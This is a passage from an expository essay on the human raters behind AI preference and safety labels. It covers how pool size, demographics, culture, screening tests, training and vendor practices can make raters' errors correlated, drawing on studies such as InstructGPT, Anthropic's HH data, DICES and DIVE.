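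The agreement rates don't show whether the raters' errors were independent either. Pairs of training raters agreed 72.6 percent of the time, and pairs of held-out raters 77.3 percent. Two raters who err independently would agree 72.6 percent of the time if each were right on about 84 percent of items. But the raters in the earlier worked example, who were right only 80 percent of the time and shared a misleading rule, agreed almost exactly as often (72.5 percent). The held-out raters may have agreed more often because they were more accurate, had more habits in common, or saw easier items.

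### Twenty prolific workers at Anthropic

Anthropic guided its raters differently but also ended up with a small group. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) invited US-based Mechanical Turk workers to chat with a model. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers had also tried workers from other countries but found the quality lower in spot checks, which they acknowledge were not a systematic study.

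They evaluated only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 percent of the data at that point. They judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept the ones they liked for the rest of the project. They later hired more people through Upwork and vetted them in a similar way. If 20 people supply 80 percent of the labels, the effective number of raters is at most 31, even if the remaining 20 percent comes from a huge crowd, and it is lower if some of the 20 did much more than others.

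Bai and colleagues gave the raters little written guidance and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. But the person having the conversation made the choice, so there was no second label to average with the first. Errors could cancel only across the whole dataset, which about 20 people dominated. Light guidance avoids the risk that a badly written rule misleads everyone, but it gives the raters' own habits more influence on the labels, and those habits matter more when the group is small.

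When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the raters only about 63 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. Bai and colleagues call the agreement poor, but they suspect the sample was unrepresentative because their preference model (their term for a reward model) also did worse on it than on the rest of the data. The disagreements aren't all rater errors, because if a label was supposed to record what the rater found helpful, a researcher with different taste can't prove it wrong.

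The raters made a clearer error with web links. They often preferred replies containing links that didn't work, although the researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. Bai and colleagues hadn't expected much fact-checking, but they point out that a dead link is probably among the easiest falsehoods to expose.

A link makes a reply look well researched, so raters who don't click it will tend to make the same mistake. Pay may have contributed, since people who earn a fixed amount per task lose money when they stop to check. The paper shows that the raters tended to make the same mistake, but it doesn't report how often, so the share of the data affected is unknown.

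### Does a larger pool help?

Other projects from the same period used more people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected feedback from 1,500 participants and compared them with raters in earlier studies. It lists 28 people for Bai and colleagues' study, none aged 55 or older, and 324 for a study by Ganguli and colleagues, 115 of whom gave demographic details.

Google reported in *LaMDA* (2022) that 116 people took part in the safety labelling for its conversational model. It acknowledged that they might not reflect its users because people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. DeepMind described the raters for its Sparrow chatbot in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), and PRISM's comparison gives demographic figures for 533 of them. With that many raters, one person's taste has little effect unless that person does far more of the labelling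 than the rest. But all of DeepMind's raters lived in the United Kingdom and had English as their first language, and 81 percent were white. Recruiting another 500 people in the same way would further dilute individual habits, but not any that British English speakers share.

The largest pool belonged to OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that aimed to create an open alternative to the companies' private data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote, rated and ranked messages in 35 languages, producing about 461,000 quality ratings. InstructGPT's data was labelled by a group less than 1/300 that size. Several volunteers could rank the same replies, and the project combined their rankings with a voting method.

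Still, a small number of very active users supplied a significant part of the dataset. The project awarded points for completed tasks and published daily, weekly and all-time leaderboards, which probably encouraged the most active volunteers to do even more. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset likely over-represents the values and interests of its most engaged contributors.

The volunteers also resembled each other in some ways. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1 percent identified as male, and the median age was 26. These respondents were only 2 percent of the volunteers, and because the survey was announced on the project's Discord chat server, active contributors were more likely to see it and respond. This bias may help in judging the labels, since active contributors supplied a disproportionate share of them.

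Publicity also shaped the pool. English dominated because the project grew out of an English-speaking community of open-source developers, and Spanish came second because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had promoted the project. The respondents still varied widely in education, reasons for taking part and knowledge of AI.

| Project | Raters | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|
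| Bai and colleagues | About 20 behind roughly 80% of the data at one stage | US-based Mechanical Turk workers at that stage |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 | 19 answered a survey; about three quarters of them under 35 |
| *LaMDA*, safety labels | 116 | Ages 25 to 34 over-represented |
| *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* | 533 with demographic figures | All UK residents with English as first language |
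| *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* | 1,500 | All gave demographic details |
| Kilcher and colleagues | More than 13,500 | 270 answered a survey; 89.1% of them male, median age 26 |

### What researchers and developers disclose now

The InstructGPT and Anthropic figures are four years old, too old to use as estimates of the companies' current pools. Newer reports don't always explain how developers choose their raters. Coyne finds that technical reports often justify such choices only partially or implicitly, or not at all. Readers then can't tell whether a developer chose a small pool to have raters apply a policy closely or to save money.

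Recent papers vary widely in what they report about their raters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports that 1,095 people took part, about 73 percent of them aged 40 or younger. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) didn't collect its raters' demographics and instead quotes 2018 figures for Mechanical Turk workers in general, 75 percent of whom were in the United States and 16 percent in India. A project that gets most of its labels from a few prolific workers could have a very different make-up from the marketplace as a whole.

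*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on reporting. It covers 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers that appeared between 2018 and 2025 at the main venues for language technology research. An AI model extracted the details from each paper. On a test set of 72 tasks, it matched the researchers' agreed answers 79.9 percent of the time, about as often as two people working separately matched each other (79.2 percent).

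Papers usually described how raters were recruited (90.4 percent of tasks) and how many items the raters had labelled (86.0 percent). They much less often mentioned any training (18.7 percent) or released guidelines detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work (34.1 percent). Readers need the details of training and guidelines to judge whether raters shared a cause of error. Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that a missing detail doesn't mean the researchers skipped the step, but readers can't check whether they did.

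Reporting has improved, with papers giving the total number of raters for 49.5 percent of tasks between 2018 and 2021 and 68.4 percent between 2022 and 2025. The share that gave the number of items per rater rose from 16.4 to 25.2 percent, although this figure is rough because even the human checkers often disagreed about it. Most of the overall improvement came before the venues introduced a checklist for authors in 2022, and progress has slowed since. Papers that used raters to evaluate a model's outputs consistently disclosed less than papers that used them to build a dataset.

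The kind of rater has changed too. The share of tasks that relied on crowdsourcing fell from 46.7 to 25.0 percent, while the share that used another specified group, such as students, experts or hired assistants, rose from 32.2 to 53.1 percent. These groups may be more skilled than an anonymous crowd. They may also have more training in common and be smaller, but the audit's comparison doesn't show their size, only how often papers stated the number of raters.

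The audit covers academic papers rather than developers' own reports. It probably overstates how much the average paper discloses, because the researchers searched for papers that mention human raters in the title or abstract. Its list of desirable details also omits how unevenly the raters shared the work. A paper on OpenBookQA could satisfy every workload item on the list by reporting 84 writers, 5,457 questions and an average of 65 questions each, without mentioning that one person wrote about 1,300 of the questions.

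## How much do raters' backgrounds change the labels?

A large pool reduces the influence of any one rater's habits, but a thousand raters who grew up in similar places may all overlook the same insult. Some researchers have found clear differences between groups of raters, while others have found that a rater's age, gender or ethnicity barely helps predict how that person will label an item. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a difference too small to predict one person's label can still determine a pool's majority label.

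### How a gap in the pool becomes a gap in the labels

Suppose a chatbot's reply contains a word that is harmless in most countries but is an ethnic slur in one. Raters who know the slur mark the reply as harmful, and the others mark it as harmless. If 10 percent of the pool know the slur and the developer asks five people at random, a majority will mark the reply as harmful less than 1 percent of the time. If 60 percent know it, a majority will mark the reply as harmful 68 percent of the time.

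Under a policy that bans slurs, those labels are errors. Raters who understand a text equally well may also react to it differently. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) summarizes a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that more conservative raters gave anti-Black statements lower toxicity scores than other raters did, but gave higher scores to texts in African American English. A mostly conservative pool would be lenient on one kind of text and strict on another, so the developer couldn't correct the labels by raising or lowering all the scores.

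If different groups of raters label different items, a difference between the items can look like a difference between the groups. In one hate speech dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters seemed to react differently to posts full of slang and misspellings. When they inspected those posts, they found that the posts happened to have more Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful. They treat the effect as a chance result of which raters labelled which posts.

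### The DICES conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) connects raters' backgrounds to the safety labels they gave. Surveys like the one of the InstructGPT contractors describe only the team. In the DICES conversations, people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into an unsafe answer, and an unusually large number of raters judged each conversation.

For DICES-350, researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, who each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three generations and four ethnic categories. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were fairly balanced by ethnicity (25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial) and by gender (57 women and 47 men). They were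 less balanced by age, with 49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people.

Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 safety questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy. The researchers counted a rater's overall verdict as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question. Of the 36,400 verdicts, just over 60 percent were safe, 33 percent were unsafe and 6 percent were unsure.

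The second set, DICES-990, has 990 conversations and compares raters in two countries. Of its 173 raters, 93 were in India and 80 in the United States. Each rater judged only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. The researchers removed 13 of these raters for poor work.

Aroyo and colleagues found that some ethnic groups in DICES-350 agreed among themselves more than others, but the ranking depends on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, while white raters agreed most by the share of raters who chose their group's most popular answer. One likely reason is that a group that calls most conversations safe will score well on the second measure even if its members disagree about which conversations are the exceptions. That kind of agreement raises alpha much less.

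### Experts against the crowd

Google's in-house trust and safety experts, who define the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, also labelled the 350 conversations. One expert gave each conversation a gold label, and a group of five experts then verified it. The gold label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe" on 30 percent, and the reverse happened on 4 percent.

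The sampling plan called for roughly equal numbers of conversations previously labeled "safe" and "unsafe". If the experts' gold labels also split evenly, the crowd accepted as safe about 60 percent of the conversations the experts considered unsafe, but flagged only 8 percent of those the experts considered safe. Careless mistakes would be spread more evenly between the two groups.

A different 104 people from the same sources would have produced mostly the same labels. With that many ratings per conversation, the chance selection of raters changes the majority only when opinion is almost evenly divided.

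Whether the experts or the crowd made the mistakes depends on what the labels are meant to record. If a label should record whether a reply breaks Google's safety rules, the experts are the better authority, and the crowd was probably wrong in most of these cases. The 34 percent is then a rough estimate of this pool's voting floor, the error rate that remains however many raters vote. That is high for a pool that the researchers chose for its diversity, but a mix of ages and ethnicities would not have helped if the raters' problem was that they knew the rules less well than the people who wrote them.

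If a label should record what people in the United States think, the crowd is the better source, and the experts were too strict. The crowd is still imperfect, because equal quotas don't match the country's population. If a label should record whether the reply would hurt someone, neither group's opinion is enough, and the developer would need evidence about the reply's effects.

The experts may also make the same errors. They work in the same profession at the same company, and the five who verified a label apparently started from a colleague's answer. Their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent judgments would be.

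### Measuring whether a group sticks together

High agreement within a group doesn't prove that its background affects the labels, because the items may just be easy for everyone. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore compare two kinds of agreement. In-group cohesion is how much the members of a group agree with each other, and cross-group cohesion is how much they agree with everyone else. Dividing one by the other gives the group association index:

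group association index = in-group cohesion / cross-group cohesion

An index of 1 means that members of a group agree with outsiders as much as with each other. A higher index suggests that they share something that affects their labels.

Prabhakaran and colleagues mainly measure in-group cohesion with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. They measure cross-group cohesion with a similar score that compares each rater in the group only with raters outside it. For white men in DICES-350, in-group cohesion is 0.218 and cross-group cohesion is 0.173, so the index, which is the ratio of the two, is about 1.26. The researchers attribute this to a strong preference for "safe", which the men chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

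There were only nine white men, so chance could have produced a high index. Ordinary significance tests don't suit this kind of data because, as *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) explains, they assume independent observations, whereas each rating depends on both the rater and the conversation. Prabhakaran and colleagues instead shuffle the demographic profiles among the 104 raters many times, leaving each person's ratings intact. The share of shuffles in which the random group of nine gets a higher index than the real group of white men is the p-value, and they call the result significant if the p-value is below 5 percent.

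Testing many groups creates another problem, because about one test in 20 will pass by chance even if background has no effect. The researchers therefore also apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. With 60 tests, the limit is 5/60 of a percent for the smallest p-value, 10/60 for the next, and so on up to 5 percent. The last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

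In the paper's main results for DICES-350, 17 figures pass the uncorrected 5 percent threshold, but only two remain significant after correction. These are the index for white men and the agreement between Latina women and everyone else, which was unusually high. Neither age nor gender has a significant effect alone. The age result deserves less weight because this paper counts 34 members of Generation Z among the 104 raters, while the original DICES paper counts 49 among the same people.

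A shared background doesn't always make raters alike. Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with each other, although this result isn't statistically significant after the correction. Their in-group cohesion was 0.073 and their cross-group cohesion was 0.134, which gives an index of 0.54. A developer who assumed that all narrow demographic groups make correlated errors might be wrong about this one.

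The patterns are clearer across countries. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analyzed D3, a dataset of social media comments rated for offensiveness by about 4,300 people in 21 countries. The index was 1.36 for raters from sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for those from North America and 1.22 for those from Western Europe, and all three results remain significant after the correction. It was close to 1 for raters from the Indian and Chinese cultural regions. These figures are much more reliable than a comparison based on nine men because each region had several hundred raters.

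### Differences between cultures

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) tested whether a rater's culture matters after accounting for age, gender and ethnicity in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They looked through 1,062 candidate records and found only eight suitable datasets with both demographic and geographic details about the raters. These were DICES-990 and D3; PRISM, which covers people's own conversations with chatbots; DIVE and CulturalFrames, which cover AI-generated images; and NLPositionality, CREHate and Severity, which cover hateful or otherwise harmful content.

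The researchers classified cultures using a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It places countries on two scales drawn from an international survey of values. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Countries with similar positions and histories form cultural zones, such as Latin America or Orthodox Europe.

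The analysis starts from a model that splits each rating into four parts:

rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + remaining error

The researchers then added demographic traits, and finally the rater's cultural zone, checking whether each addition improved the fit. For datasets with yes-or-no labels, they used an equivalent model of the odds. The cultural zone improved the fit beyond demographics in six of the eight datasets, but it reduced the unexplained variation in strictness among raters by an average of only 4.6 percent.

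CulturalFrames accounts for half of that average, which is 2.7 percent without it. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged their own set of images, so the effect of strict raters is harder to separate from the effect of offensive images than in the other datasets.

| Dataset | Variation in strictness explained by culture, beyond demographics | Items unsafe to one cultural quadrant only |
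|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | 18.5% | Not calculated |
| DICES-990 | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| D3 | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| Severity | 3.2% | 3.0% (2 of 66) |
| NLPositionality | 2.1% (not significant) | 11.1% (1 of 9) |
| CREHate | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| PRISM | 1.1% | Not calculated |
| DIVE | None | 13.9% |

The last column comes from a separate analysis of individual items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the cultural map into four quadrants and estimated the probability that most people in each would consider an item unsafe. They call an item culturally sensitive if there is probably only one quadrant where most people would object. In D3, for example, one comment scolded the Roman Catholic Church for being slow to wise up. None of the eight raters from countries with secular and self-expression values found it harmful, but all five from countries with traditional and self-expression values did.

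About 10 percent of items met this definition in most of the datasets. In DICES-990, 107 of the 130 conversations that met it were rated unsafe only by the quadrant with traditional and survival values, which in this dataset must be the raters in India. A developer who hired only in the United States would probably have labelled those 107 conversations safe.

The 10 percent figure is less reliable than the result about strictness, because the method accepts quadrants with as few as three raters. Suppose two quadrants have three raters each, and 30 percent of people in both would call an item unsafe. Even with no cultural difference, the method would flag the item about one time in six because of chance variation in who gets asked.

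This risk is smaller in D3 and DICES-990, which have dozens of ratings per item, but it remains for items that divide raters almost evenly. When the researchers required a probability of 70 percent instead of 50, the share of culturally sensitive items fell to about 3 percent. They call their results a rough estimate.

Whether these items are mislabeled depends on what the label is meant to do. A pool with no raters from one quadrant will wrongly label them safe if the label should warn of harm to any large cultural group, but "safe" may be correct if the label should record the view of a worldwide majority.

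### How little a background predicts

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that rater traits explained between 0.5 and 10.6 percent of the variation in each of ten sets of labels for tasks such as spotting toxicity and irony, even though some of the datasets recorded attitudes as well as demographics. For comparison, similar traits explained 72 percent of the variation in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election.

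The share of variation in labels that raters' traits explain depends on the task. In *iNews* (2025), people rated how strongly news items stirred their emotions. The news items alone explained 13.1 percent of the variation, and adding the raters' traits raised this to 28.6 percent. Safety labels seem closer to Hu and Collier's tasks, where much of the variation came from the text and much of the rest remained unexplained.

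In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) instead tried to predict individual labels. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. They trained a model on toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States, with a separate component for each rater. They then added components shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned raters to groups at random.

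The model did no better with real groups than with random ones. For women, it scored 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. None of the differences between the models was statistically significant. However, the model had already learned from about 20 labels by each rater. A rater's gender may add nothing to those labels but still help predict how a new rater will label.

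In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving a language model each rater's age, gender, race and education helps it predict that rater's labels. They trained the model on five tasks, one of which used the DICES-350 safety labels. The personal details improved its predictions when it had seen other labels by the same people, though an identification number for each rater improved them much more. The details made almost no difference when the model had to predict the labels of new people.

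The improvement for familiar raters came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those traits are enough to identify her. The model had mostly learned to recognize individuals and had learned little about the groups they belonged to.

A similar confusion may explain some earlier reports of group differences. Pei and Jurgens found effects of age and gender in POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness. Maurer and colleagues found no such general effects when they allowed each rater a personal level of strictness, and they suggest that this change may account for the different result. An analysis without this allowance treats 50 labels from one strict older person as if they came from 50 people, so a few strict individuals can make their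 whole age group look strict.

But Maurer and colleagues found that some traits mattered for particular texts or in combination. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In a hate speech dataset, older raters gave lower scores than younger ones among conservatives but higher scores among liberals, so an average over all older raters would hide both patterns. These findings are tentative, because when the researchers split the D3 raters into two similar halves, only about half of the effects they detected appeared in both.

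The most recent evidence that raters' backgrounds have little effect on labels comes from *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 550 people chose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people per dilemma. American and English raters both chose the more assertive action 49 percent of the time. Even the largest gaps were modest, with raters under 35 choosing the more empathetic action 47 percent of the time, compared with 41 or 42 percent in the older groups.

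This is good evidence that the groups had similar overall leanings, but it doesn't show that they agreed on individual dilemmas. Two groups could each choose the empathetic action half the time but never in the same dilemma. Most of the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and they gave advice about social situations rather than safety labels.

### Small differences between people, large differences between pools

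Groups can differ on average even when group membership predicts individuals' labels poorly. Suppose 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B would mark a certain reply as harmful. If we guess each person's label from their group, we will be right 60 percent of the time, only slightly better than tossing a coin. When the groups are equally large, membership explains 4 percent of the variation in labels.

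If a developer hires raters from only one group and takes a majority vote, a panel of five labels the reply harmful 68 percent of the time when the raters come from group A and 32 percent when they come from group B. With 101 raters, the figures are 98 and 2 percent, so the choice of group almost completely determines the label.

The developer would have trouble noticing this from inter-rater agreement. Two members of group A give the same label 52 percent of the time, while two people from an evenly mixed pool do so 50 percent of the time.

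Differences on a few items are even easier to miss. Suppose that on 90 percent of the items, half of each group chooses "harmful". On the other 10 percent, 80 percent of group A chooses "harmful" but only 20 percent of group B does. A regression like Hu and Collier's, which gives each trait one average effect across all texts, would attribute about 0.4 percent of the variation to group membership. Yet on the items where the groups differ, the majority vote of five raters would be "harmful" 94 percent of the time if all five came from group A and 6 percent of the time if they came from group B.

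The 2025 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues is evidence against differences that large between broad demographic groups in the United States. A model that had learned such differences would predict new raters' labels about three percentage points more accurately, but the experiment found almost no improvement. It doesn't rule out smaller or rarer differences, especially on tasks with few raters to learn from, such as DICES-350, which has 104. It also had no raters from other countries, and the strongest evidence that background matters comes from D3 and DICES-990, which did.

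For a developer, the country where raters live probably matters more than their exact mix of ages and genders, although some items can be exceptions. Maurer and colleagues suggest, for instance, that many women of different backgrounds should label texts with slurs against women.

Mixing the pool doesn't by itself produce correct labels. If the developer in the first example hires equally from both groups, about half the raters will mark the reply as harmful, and the majority label will depend on chance. But the developer can then see the disagreement and use the target standard to decide whether one group has missed something or the two have different values.

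## How do screening, training and vendors make raters alike?

Raters from many backgrounds can still make correlated errors if they all pass the same test and learn the same answers. Before paid work begins, developers and vendors usually test raters, train them and correct their practice answers. They then keep checking the paid work and drop raters who do badly. Each step compares raters' answers with answers that someone on the project considers right, so a mistake in those reference answers can spread through the whole team.

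### The InstructGPT screening test

When OpenAI's researchers hired raters for InstructGPT, they asked candidates to flag sensitive text, meaning anything that might provoke strong negative feelings, and to rank model outputs by quality. The researchers had labelled the same material themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

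The researchers aimed for at least 75 percent agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. These cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was a judgment call. For the rankings, 75 percent was demanding, since the researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries had agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

If these raters later agreed with the researchers, that would be weak evidence that their labels were right, because the researchers had hired them partly for agreeing. Selecting for agreement makes sense if raters are supposed to apply the researchers' judgment to more data. But researchers sometimes misapply their own standard, and the test then favours candidates who make the same mistakes.

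The question about cultural groups may have made the team more varied. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to find people who could collectively recognize a wide range of sensitive content. The test doesn't seem to have made the raters unusually uniform, since the held-out raters, who never took it, agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened raters did. However, a overall agreement rate can hide mistakes that raters share on a few kinds of item.

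### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose a policy bans slurs used as insults but allows replies that explain what a slur means. A researcher writing the answer key for a 40-item screening test forgets the exception and marks eight explanations as harmful. Half of the candidates make the same mistake, and the rest apply the policy correctly. Every candidate also makes random errors on 15 percent of items.

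Candidates who share the researcher's mistake match the answer key 85 percent of the time on average. Candidates who read the policy correctly also match the key 85 percent of the time on 32 items, but only 15 percent of the time on the eight items affected by the mistake, for an average of 71 percent. With a cutoff of 75 percent, 97 percent of the candidates who share the mistake pass, compared with 32 percent of those who read the policy correctly.

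The test therefore raises the share of people with the mistaken reading from 50 percent of candidates to 75 percent of the team. If five people drawn at random judge a reply that explains a slur, their majority label is wrong 50 percent of the time without the test and 80 percent with it. On material like the test, average agreement with the researcher rises from 78 to 82 percent, while true accuracy falls from 78 to 74 percent.

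The same test is very good at excluding careless people. Someone who guesses on every item has about one chance in 900 of passing.

The test rejects many qualified candidates because a fifth of its answer key is wrong. If the researcher had marked only two explanations as harmful, 91 percent of the candidates who read the policy correctly would have passed.

### From onboarding to dismissal

Raters who pass may still learn the mistake during onboarding, when a trainer goes through the test and explains why the eight replies count as harmful. Practice items with feedback, like those in the ChaosNLI project, have the same effect. A single correction can change how a rater labels every similar item.

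OpenAI also answered the InstructGPT raters' questions in a shared chat room. This clears up confusion efficiently, but one confident answer can settle a question for all forty raters. If they each worked out separately how to judge explanations of slurs, for example, they might reach different conclusions, and their disagreement would alert the researchers.

Raters also advise each other. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors on recent OpenAI projects use Slack channels, where many post an example of someone's work and ask whether AI wrote it. According to one contractor, the answer is usually yes. Two reviewers who have read the same reply no longer judge that example independently.

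Once paid work begins, hidden test questions repeat the screening. Suppose their answer key has the same share of errors as the key for the test about slurs. A rater who reads the policy correctly might score 75 percent or above on 40 questions by luck, but fewer than 2 percent of such raters would still be at that level after 400. More checking makes things worse in this case because it measures agreement with a faulty key more precisely.

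When raters disagree, many projects ask a senior person, the adjudicator, to decide. This works well if the adjudicator knows the policy better than the raters do. But the adjudicator never sees an item if all the raters give it the same wrong label. The adjudicator's own habits determine the final label on the items they do review.

The last step is dismissal. Cox obtained an internal document for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects and try to catch those who use AI. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Its instructions are to judge the overall pattern and not to explain suspicions, since explaining them would help people hide their AI use.

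The ban on AI helps keep raters' labels independent, because raters who consult the same chatbot would share its errors. But if reviewers tend to mistake one natural writing style for a chatbot's, people who write that way will gradually disappear from the pool. They can't easily correct the mistake if no one tells them why they are suspected.

### Trained policy raters and a diverse crowd

Training might also lead raters to overlook the same harms. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) compared trained raters with a demographically mixed crowd on AI-generated images. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people tried to get harmful images from innocent-looking prompts. Five professional raters trained in safety policy had already labeled each pair "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure".

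The researchers recruited the new pool in the United States and the United Kingdom. They sought roughly equal numbers in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic categories. After quality checks, 637 people remained. Each rated about 50 pairs, and each pair received about 32 ratings.

The crowd rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Rastogi and colleagues kept the higher of each person's two scores and used the most common of these as the crowd's rating of the pair.

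By majority vote, the policy raters called 24 percent of the pairs unsafe. Judged against the crowd's verdict, they missed a large share of the harmful pairs that involved bias or stereotypes and a smaller share of the sexually explicit and violent ones. Two automatic safety filters also did badly on bias. The table shows how often the policy raters and both filters all called a pair safe.

| Type of harm | Pairs | All three called it safe |
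|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) |
| Violent | 250 | 87 (35%) |

Rastogi and colleagues point out that recognizing bias takes more knowledge of context and culture. Measuring agreement among the policy raters would not have revealed the problem, because on average more than four of the five gave the same label.

However, the result partly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs, because they deliberately favoured images that had divided opinion. All five policy raters agreed with the submitter that the pair was unsafe for 44 percent of the source collection, but for only 5.5 percent of DIVE. By the paper's counts, a majority of the policy raters called about 53 percent of the source collection unsafe. Leaving out most of the obvious cases removed many harmful images that the policy raters had caught, so they would probably have missed a smaller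 share of the harmful images in the full collection.

The two groups also answered different questions. A policy rater can correctly report that an image breaks no rule even if many people find it harmful. Keeping the higher of each person's two scores also made the crowd's ratings stricter.

The crowd's screening may have had a similar effect. The researchers manually reviewed anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times in a session of about 55 items. This helps catch people who click without looking, but a reviewer could also exclude someone who sincerely found most of the images harmless.

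Even if the policy raters overlooked bias, training may not be the reason. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the policy raters' demographics, so they can't separate the effects of policy knowledge from the effects of culture and experience. Among the crowd raters, a Black rater had a 57 percent chance of giving a higher harm score than a white rater, and a woman had a 55 percent chance of giving a higher score than a man, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Scores barely differed between generations.

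The researchers also simulated panels of five. White panels tended to pass 17 bias pairs that panels of the other raters flagged. South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs that panels of the other raters passed. If the policy raters were mostly white, that could explain some of what they missed.

A researcher could separate the two causes by giving policy training to a random half of the diverse crowd and comparing the halves. DIVE is good evidence that a trained team and a diverse crowd can reach different verdicts, but only weak evidence that training causes the difference. Training doesn't always make raters more lenient, since Google's experts were stricter than the crowd on the DICES conversations.

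### A newcomer joins the team

A smaller project shows what can happen when a new rater joins experienced ones. For *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), Baes, Kang and colleagues collected 470 news and Reddit texts that mention conditions such as depression and schizophrenia. Psychology professors and PhD students judged whether each text expressed stigma.

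In the second of four rounds, three experienced raters all gave the same answer on 62 percent of the texts. In the third round, a PhD student new to the project replaced a professor, and three-way agreement fell to 39 percent.

| Raters compared | Round 2 (120 texts) | Round 3 (150 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| The two who stayed | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| First who stayed and third rater | 70.0% | 54.0% |
| Second who stayed and third rater | 85.0% | 55.3% |
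| All three | 61.7% | 39.3% |

The professor was the third rater in round 2, and the newcomer took over in round 3. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7 percent of the texts, while the other two raters found it in 30.0 and 24.7 percent.

Because the totals differ so much, the newcomer's agreement with the others could not have exceeded 63 and 58 percent, even if the newcomer had marked every text they marked. The actual figures imply that each of the others marked at most seven texts that the newcomer did not. The newcomer mostly saw stigma where they did, but also in about 60 more texts, which looks more like a lower threshold for stigma than like carelessness.

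The experienced raters may have developed a shared sense of what counts as stigma, which the newcomer lacked. But in round 3 the team also introduced an explicit decision rule and used different texts, and a student had replaced a professor. The two raters who stayed kept agreeing at a steady rate, which makes it less likely that the rule or the texts confused everyone, although they had more experience to help them interpret the rule.

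The two experienced raters still disagreed on almost a third of the texts, so experience hadn't made them uniform. With only one newcomer, we can't tell how newcomers behave in general, and we also can't tell whose threshold was right.

Baes and colleagues settled disagreements through discussion, revised the guidelines, and gave the raters a training exercise before the fourth round. Steps like these can raise agreement because the group works out the right answer together or because a newcomer adopts the group's habits.

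### Time limits, pay and strain

Errors from tiredness cancel out less well when everyone works under the same deadline or quota.

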